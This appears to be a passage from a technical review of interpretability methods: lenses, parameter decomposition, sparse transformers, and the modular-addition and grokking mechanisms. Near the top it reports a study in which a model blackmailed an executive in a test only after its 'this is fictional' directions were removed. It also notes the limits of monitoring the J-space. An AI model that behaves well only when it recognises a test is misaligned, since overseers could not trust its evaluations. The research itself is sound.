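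Other computations bypass the J-space. After a swap of "Spanish" and "French", Sonnet 4.5 labeled a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, yet continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

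In a safety test that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test.

Outside evidence is limited so far. The paper's accompanying commentaries, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, include Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for tokens that another model, Minerva-7B, represents internally but suppresses in its output. The J-lens detected slightly more than the logit lens at every depth, for example 25 versus 21 in the later middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues also say the logit lens captures much of the same structure.

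A single average Jacobian may work poorly in some contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the J++-lens, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combines the results.

Other limits are harder to remove. The basic lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and no one can interpret some of the lists. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold no reportable concepts or the lens can't read them. They also warn against relying on the J-space alone to monitor a model, because a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might never appear in it.

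## Can the weights be broken into simple parts?

Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens describe a network's activations, and transcoders replace its layers with approximations. None of these methods breaks the weights into parts, though the weights determine what the network computes.

### Why singular value decomposition isn't enough

The standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces is singular value decomposition, the same operation that PCA applies to activations. For a weight matrix it gives

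W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It reads one number from the input x, the dot product vᵢ·x, then multiplies that number by sᵢ and writes the result along the direction uᵢ. The number of pieces equals the rank of W. The read directions vᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions uᵢ.

The result depends only on W, so it ignores which inputs occur and what the network does next. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, each with a bias of −0.6, and the rows of its weight matrix are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Feature A gives the input (1, 0) and feature B gives (0.6, 0.8). The whole matrix makes the first neuron respond only to A and the second only to B:

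| Part of W that we keep | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| First row | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second row | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Larger singular piece | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Smaller singular piece | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If we split the matrix by rows, each input needs only one piece. For input A, the second row contributes 0.6 to the second neuron, but the bias cancels it, so removing that row makes no difference. Each singular piece contributes to both neurons, so both inputs need both pieces.

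Splitting by rows won't always work, because a mechanism may be spread over many neurons. A matrix can also need more pieces than its rank. For example, a matrix that reads the pentagon model's five features from two dimensions has a rank of at most 2, but may need five pieces. Early studies used singular value decomposition to look for interpretable directions, but *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes these methods as limited.

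### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ U_cV_cᵀ. Each piece, or subcomponent, reads along V_c and writes along U_c. The directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the rank. Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs some way to choose. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

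1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is the least obvious. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" pieces together could miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, which shows that they matter.

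The third requirement also rules out a lookup table, in which each training input has its own piece that produces the right output for that input alone. Such a table would explain nothing about the network. It fails the requirement because the pieces for other inputs may be switched on at any time, and they would spoil the output.

A rank-one piece isn't always simple enough to meet the fourth requirement, because it can combine unrelated mechanisms. If two such mechanisms, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, write in the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty on pieces that matter often, which encourages training to split such mixtures.

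### From random to adversarial ablation

In the first version of the method, from early 2025, every component was as large as the whole network. It also relied on gradients to estimate which components mattered, and researchers had to guess in advance how many an input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one pieces and random ablation. They trained small auxiliary networks to predict each piece's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. They then multiplied the piece by

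m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, and one with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises large values of g and any difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks. This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

Random masks may miss the few combinations that do serious damage. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also uses gradient ascent to look for the masks that change the output most, and trains the pieces so that the output changes little even under those masks. It keeps the part of each matrix that the pieces fail to capture as a remainder. Training shrinks this remainder and also ablates it.

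### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues, mostly at Goodfire or the MATS research programme, applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 did anything. An average token position used 205 of those 9,972, or about 2%.

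They measured how well the pieces reproduce the model by its loss, and by how far through its original training the model had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

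The last figure looks poor, but few papers on other methods report one. In an earlier project, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents gave a figure of 10%.

The adversarial results are more worrying. The KL divergence from the original output, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore changes the output drastically, so the decomposition only partly meets the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up small amounts of interference from parts that the model isn't using, but they don't know how much is enough.

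They also compared the subcomponents with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers with one or the other. For a given number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the loss less, partly because they had been trained to reproduce the final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. With matched objectives, the subcomponents no longer did better in every comparison, but their performance depended less on being tested the same way they were trained. In a test where a language model picks the odd one out among several texts, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders if the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

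The clearest advantage is that the subcomponents don't split. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but the pieces of the query and key matrices can span all the heads in a layer. Each attention score is then a sum of contributions, one from each pairing of a query piece with a key piece.

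In the model's second layer, one such pair is active on nearly every token and makes the model attend to recent tokens. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and earlier work would have called it the "previous token head". But the same pair has a similar effect in several other heads. Ablating its query piece greatly reduces those heads' attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query pieces has little effect.

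The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and newlines, which directs attention to the last boundary in the text. A more specialised query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects attention only after "it", "there" or "here", because it needs a matching key piece. It is crude and may connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

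### A pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main pathways. In one, the first MLP layer detects that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer copies this information to the position of "lost". In the other, MLP layers detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it. Ablating one attention piece from the first pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his".

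Six subcomponents along these pathways, with the rest switched off, were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the full model's. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers switched the others back on by the amounts that hurt the prediction most. The six are not the whole circuit, because they promote "her" without suppressing the parts of the model that would predict something else.

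A circuit chosen to withstand such masks had 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150. Of the 150, 95 also appear at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown". The six most important subcomponents for "his" are less specific to one gender. They produce "his" even when the prompt is about the princess, which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

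Their other example is "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" at a probability of 0.547. The steps are roughly these:

1. In the second layer, attention carries information about the "<" to the position of "v".
2. In the third layer, this information helps to trigger a query for opening brackets, which finds the "<" again and copies more detail about it.
3. MLP pieces in the third and fourth layers then promote ">" in particular.

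Ablating the pieces in step 1 lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Ablating those in step 2 lowers it to 0.02, but the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket. Ablating two MLP pieces from step 3 lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046, with some of the lost probability again going to other closing symbols. These results fit the proposed steps well.

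But the circuit has 158 pieces, and its graph shows only how strongly they influence one another on this prompt. The graph is a good outline of the algorithm, but it leaves out most of the steps, so nobody could use it to calculate the output without the original model.

### Changing the weights by hand

Each piece has one read direction and one write direction, so researchers can try to edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and pointed its write direction at the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

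A conventional low-rank update trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers also chose an unusually easy task, since the model has several pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit therefore shows that they understood what this piece does, but not that hand editing is a better tool than training.

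Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more impressive edit in a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. They decomposed only the weights needed for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". They left the rest of each matrix as one catch-all piece. They then swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". Its other predictions barely changed, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. They had not trained the pieces for such swaps, and they tried only these two pairs.

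The targeted method also takes less compute than the full decomposition. For the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey used about 7% as much to extract 1,638 pieces for CSS, a language for styling web pages. A model made of these pieces alone handled CSS fairly well but failed on other languages.

They also report that when two full decompositions of the same model started from different random numbers, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. That is well above the value for random directions, but we would hope for a value close to 1 if the pieces were the network's own mechanisms. Two targeted decompositions for numpy and pandas agreed much better.

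### Tying the pieces to activations

Cao and colleagues' method, from September 2026, links each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the residual stream. A sparse encoder, like that of a sparse autoencoder, decides which features are present, and a piece is on only when its feature is. The prediction for the matrix's output is

ŷ = Σ g_c(v_c·x)u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is present and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ directly with the matrix's real output, so it doesn't have to work backwards from the model's final predictions.

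Cao and colleagues tested this on one matrix from each of three models. A language model had to find the one text out of five that came from a different piece, so guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded pieces | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

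Edits with the new pieces were also more precise. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces chosen for one feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial decomposition.

The adversarial method did no better than guessing on Gemma, which counts against it, at least in its current form. However, Cao and colleagues applied it to a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model at once. The new method also drops two important requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the output survive arbitrary ablations. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the result is again partly an imitation of the weights and may be less faithful even if it is more readable.

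### Are learned algorithms too spread out to decompose?

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, argues that algorithms are spread across all of a network's weight matrices in a way that no decomposition of the finished weights can find. Xu trained small transformers to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² at once, all modulo 97. Xu trained one model for each combination of three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. All 15 models eventually got over 97% of unseen problems right.

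Xu then tried to rebuild each model from a compressed version of ΔW, the difference between its final and initial weights. One method kept only the 64 largest singular pieces of each matrix. The other took snapshots of all the weights during training, applied PCA to them and kept only the first few directions. Three directions restored 57% to 99% accuracy, and five restored at least 93%:

| Model | Weight decay | 64 pieces per matrix | 5 training directions |
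|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 67% | 97% |
| Small | 1.0 | 3.5% | 97% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 87% | 95% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 3.3% | 99% |
| Large | 0.1 | 74% | 97% |
| Large | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99% |

Xu concludes that the learned algorithm is low-rank as a path through training but full-rank in each matrix, and calls this "holographic encoding". The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion.

The damage from truncation depends heavily on weight decay. The paper's introduction gives an average accuracy of about 1% after truncation, but its table shows accuracies from 3% to 87%. The 87% comes from a medium model that kept half of its singular components, so that model is not full-rank in any useful sense.

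The truncation may also be measuring noise from the random initial weights. Over such long runs, weight decay should have erased those weights almost completely. ΔW would then contain the initial matrix with its sign reversed, and truncating ΔW would leave some of that randomness in the rebuilt model. Stronger weight decay usually makes the learned weights smaller relative to this noise, which could explain why truncation then does more harm. The singular values fit this explanation. In most of Xu's models, about half of them held 90% of the squared size of ΔW, and 77% to 80% held 99%. For a square matrix of random numbers, the figures are about 51% and 77%. Truncating the final weights would be a better test, but Xu truncated only ΔW.

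The five training directions take more numbers to store than the model itself. Each direction has one number per parameter, so for the small model, with 315,427 parameters, five directions take about 1.6 million numbers. A single direction, ΔW itself, would be enough to restore any trained network perfectly. The fact that a few directions suffice therefore gives some information about the path that training took, but little about how simple the algorithm is.

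Xu also reports that the three tasks are cleanly separate in the activations but entangled in the weights. However, the experiment behind this claim removed directions from the weights. Removing ten directions chosen for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by at most one point. If anything, this shows that the weights contain directions specific to each task. Xu's results are a good reason not to rely on truncated singular value decomposition, but they don't rule out methods that choose pieces by their effects.

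### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

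They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (such as neurons and single channels of an attention head) that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. The connections between nodes are individual nonzero weights.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. Later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value:

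| Signal | String opened with " | String opened with ' |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector (key) | Positive | Positive |
| Quote type (value) | Positive | Negative |
| What the head copies to the last token | Positive | Negative |
| Prediction | " | ' |

The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This is a complete algorithm for the task, with every intermediate result matched to a part of the network. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model, so these parts may also do other things.

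Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would also cause errors. The full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Predicting errors on new kinds of input is better evidence for an explanation than reproducing correct answers, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict those errors.

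Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. They warn that fixing nodes at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori's 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same concern in its title.

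Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

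### Can anyone understand a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights on ordinary text, not just on chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those tokens. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

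To score a function, they kept the weight at zero except where the function returns true, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also did the reverse. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, which excludes descriptions such as "always". They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text:

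| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing, and it held up when four different language models wrote the descriptions. The dense models' scores on the original text also show that an automatic description can easily fit by chance.

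Even in the best model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some have too little effect to measure reliably, and others may have functions that a short program can't easily express. The descriptions that pass specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most depend on a single token or its neighbours, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found none that track something across a prompt, such as whether the text is inside an open string.

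## How does a small network add numbers modulo a prime?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with ordinary, dense weights to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out how it does so. This is the best-known case of a recovered algorithm.

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. You add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, so 100 + 20 gives 7 modulo 113. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. It reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and outputs a logit for each possible answer from 0 to 112.

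The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues had reported this late generalisation on small algorithmic tasks in *Grokking* (2022) and named it grokking. The pattern depends on the amount of training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on at least 60% of the questions, it generalised straight away, and with 20% or less it failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs.

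### Addition as rotation

The algorithm places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle. The algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. This gives the sum modulo p because numbers that differ by p are k full turns apart and so land on the same point.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. With w = 2πk/p, it does the following:

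1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these values to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over several frequencies k.

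Step 3 needs no further multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for each answer. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97, which is where 2 lies on the circle. The scores are then:

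| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding the second increases the lead to 1.60, whereas doubling the weight on the first would increase it only to 0.75. The second frequency helps because it gives low scores to 1 and 3, the wrong answers that score highest at the first frequency.

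This matters much more for 113 numbers. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the answer eight places above the right one scores almost as high as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and the best wrong answer 2.59.

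The algorithm also explains the network's low-rank structure. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies take up only 10 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions. The network adds by rotation, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, which has a month circle but doesn't rotate around it to add months.

### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong. Later parts of the network seem to use just five of them, so the sixth is another structure that is present but apparently unused. The attention fractions and the neurons' activations also rise and fall in waves as a and b change.

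Periodic activations are only suggestive, but the algorithm also makes precise predictions about the weights. The 113 × 512 matrix that maps neurons to logits should contain only the waves cos(wc) and sin(wc) for the five key frequencies, which would give it a rank of 10. A matrix built from just those waves differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. (It is the product of two weight matrices, so it can have a low rank even if neither of them does.)

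The neurons' activations along the ten matching directions should follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these waves account for 93% to 98% of the variance. The formula in step 4, with five adjustable coefficients, accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

They then intervened on the network and measured its loss:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
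| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions of MLP activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

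The simplified versions often have a lower loss than the network, probably because they leave out remnants of memorisation. This is good evidence that the discarded parts don't help. However, a version that outperforms the network doesn't describe it exactly, and we can't tell from the loss what accounts for the remaining 5% of the variance in the logits.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also varied the prime, the amount of data and the number of layers, and every model that generalised with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The formula did not always fit as well, though, and in one model trained on 80% of the questions it accounted for only 64% of the variance in the logits.

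### What happens before the sudden improvement

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it during training. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the algorithm improves. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training questions without those frequencies. Removing them should barely affect a network that relies on memorised answers, so the excluded loss rises when the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

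| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

The algorithm therefore develops gradually, well before the network's answers to unseen questions improve. The sudden improvement comes when weight decay removes the memorised solution, which needs larger weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also produce grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

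These measures depend on the key frequencies, which researchers can identify only from a network that has already learned them. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the improvement would come.

### How can ReLU neurons multiply?

The original account is least complete at step 2, because a neuron adds up its inputs and has no operation for multiplying them. Attention can form some of the products. In two of the four heads, the attention fractions are waves in a and b, and they multiply values that contain waves of the same frequency. The other two heads' fractions offset each other, so together these heads just strengthen the embeddings. The MLP must therefore form the products for the remaining frequencies.

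Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance. These formulas describe what the neurons compute, but not how their weights and ReLUs produce it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a simpler transformer that adds modulo 59 and always gives a and b equal attention.

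With equal attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle. The average has a cosine coordinate of cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2) and a sine coordinate of cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2). It lies at half the angle we want, or directly opposite, so the MLP has to double the angle. This is a variant of the algorithm above, which multiplies the two inputs.

A ReLU can double an angle because cutting off the negative half of a wave introduces a component with twice the frequency. Each neuron shifts the wave by its own phase φ before applying the ReLU, and its output weights have a phase of 2φ. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the unwanted components nearly cancel when the network adds up the neurons. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π:

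∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues found the doubled phases in the trained weights and used the integral to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on every input. They also explained that when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, where cos(w(a−b)/2) is close to zero, the network compensates by using a second set of frequencies, twice the key ones.

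*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled phases in a two-layer network without attention that adds modulo 23. It also derives the logits for an idealised version of the network whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, with every frequency used equally and perfectly balanced phases. Up to a constant factor, the logit for c given inputs a and b is −1, plus p/2 if c = a + b, plus p/4 if c = 2a, plus another p/4 if c = 2b, where the equalities are modulo p.

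For 3 + 6 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 6 (twice 3) and for 5 (twice 6), and −1 for the rest. The false peaks come from the factor that depends on a − b, and balancing the phases doesn't remove them. The network still gets the answer right because the true peak is higher.

If this account is correct, the network should need only the part of the ReLU that treats x and −x alike. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to chance, about 4%, with x or x³. This is impressive evidence, because most changes to a network's nonlinear function would probably ruin its accuracy.

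### Why does training find these frequencies?

Training finds sines and cosines partly because of the symmetry of the task. Increasing a by 1 moves every answer one place around the circle, and waves are the patterns that change only in phase under such shifts. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, used this symmetry to derive the frequencies from the training data instead of assuming them. They showed that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, each frequency initially grows almost independently of the others.

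*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proves a related result for neurons that square their inputs. Early in feature learning, training adjusts each neuron to increase an energy function that measures how well its output matches the labels. For an odd modulus, the neuron has a single frequency at every local maximum of this function, and all the maxima are equally high. The task therefore favours no frequency over another, which fits the finding that different runs settle on different frequencies.

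He and colleagues explain how a neuron comes to have only one frequency. The neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. A small early lead therefore compounds until one frequency dominates. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which one does. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, that frequencies with strong initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive.

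The input encoding can also determine the order in which the network learns frequencies. The usual encoding gives every frequency the same strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead encoded the numbers with three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order.

It is less clear why a network keeps only a few frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that each neuron has a single frequency in the solutions with the largest margin between right and wrong answers. But each of these solutions uses every frequency, whereas the transformer used five of 56. Limited embedding size may be one reason, since Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived in larger embeddings. The training method also affects the number. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that add modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies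 to recover 95% of their test accuracy after standard training with the Adam optimiser, and 9.3 after training with another learning rule.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) also helps explain the delay. It argues that weight decay keeps the network from fitting its training targets exactly, and that the small remaining error continues to strengthen the useful frequencies after every training answer is correct. The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the paper reports this scaling in both a simple network and a one-layer transformer. But it notes that some linear models, whose features never change, show the same scaling, so the timing alone can't confirm the explanation.

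Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) give more direct evidence in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. In 20 runs with a small network, test accuracy rose from zero to over 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training questions. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the hidden neurons already contained the information needed to answer them.

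*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. The researchers took the phases from networks that had failed to generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. They put these phases into idealised networks with clean waves, which reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The originals must therefore have learned useful phases. But because the researchers supplied the clean waves, the result doesn't establish that the failed networks were already running the whole algorithm.

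## How do language models copy patterns and keep track of names?

Unlike the networks that only add modulo 113, a language model does many things at once, so researchers usually pick one behaviour, such as repeating a phrase, and look for the parts of the model that produce it.

### Induction heads

If a text has already mentioned the Dursleys, a model that reaches "Durs" again should predict "ley". Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that make this kind of prediction in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and named them induction heads. After any sequence of the form "A B … A", an induction head makes B more likely.

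This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, marks each position with the token that came just before it. The later one, the induction head, looks for a position whose mark matches the current token, and copies the token it finds there. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Durs ley met Mr Durs":

| Position | Token | Mark (previous token) | Does the mark match "Durs"? |
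|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | None | No |
| 2 | Durs | Mrs | No |
| 3 | ley | Durs | Yes |
| 4 | met | ley | No |
| 5 | Mr | met | No |
| 6 | Durs | Mr | No |

If a match gives an attention score of 5 and everything else gives 0, the head puts 97% of its attention on position 3. It then raises the logit for "ley".

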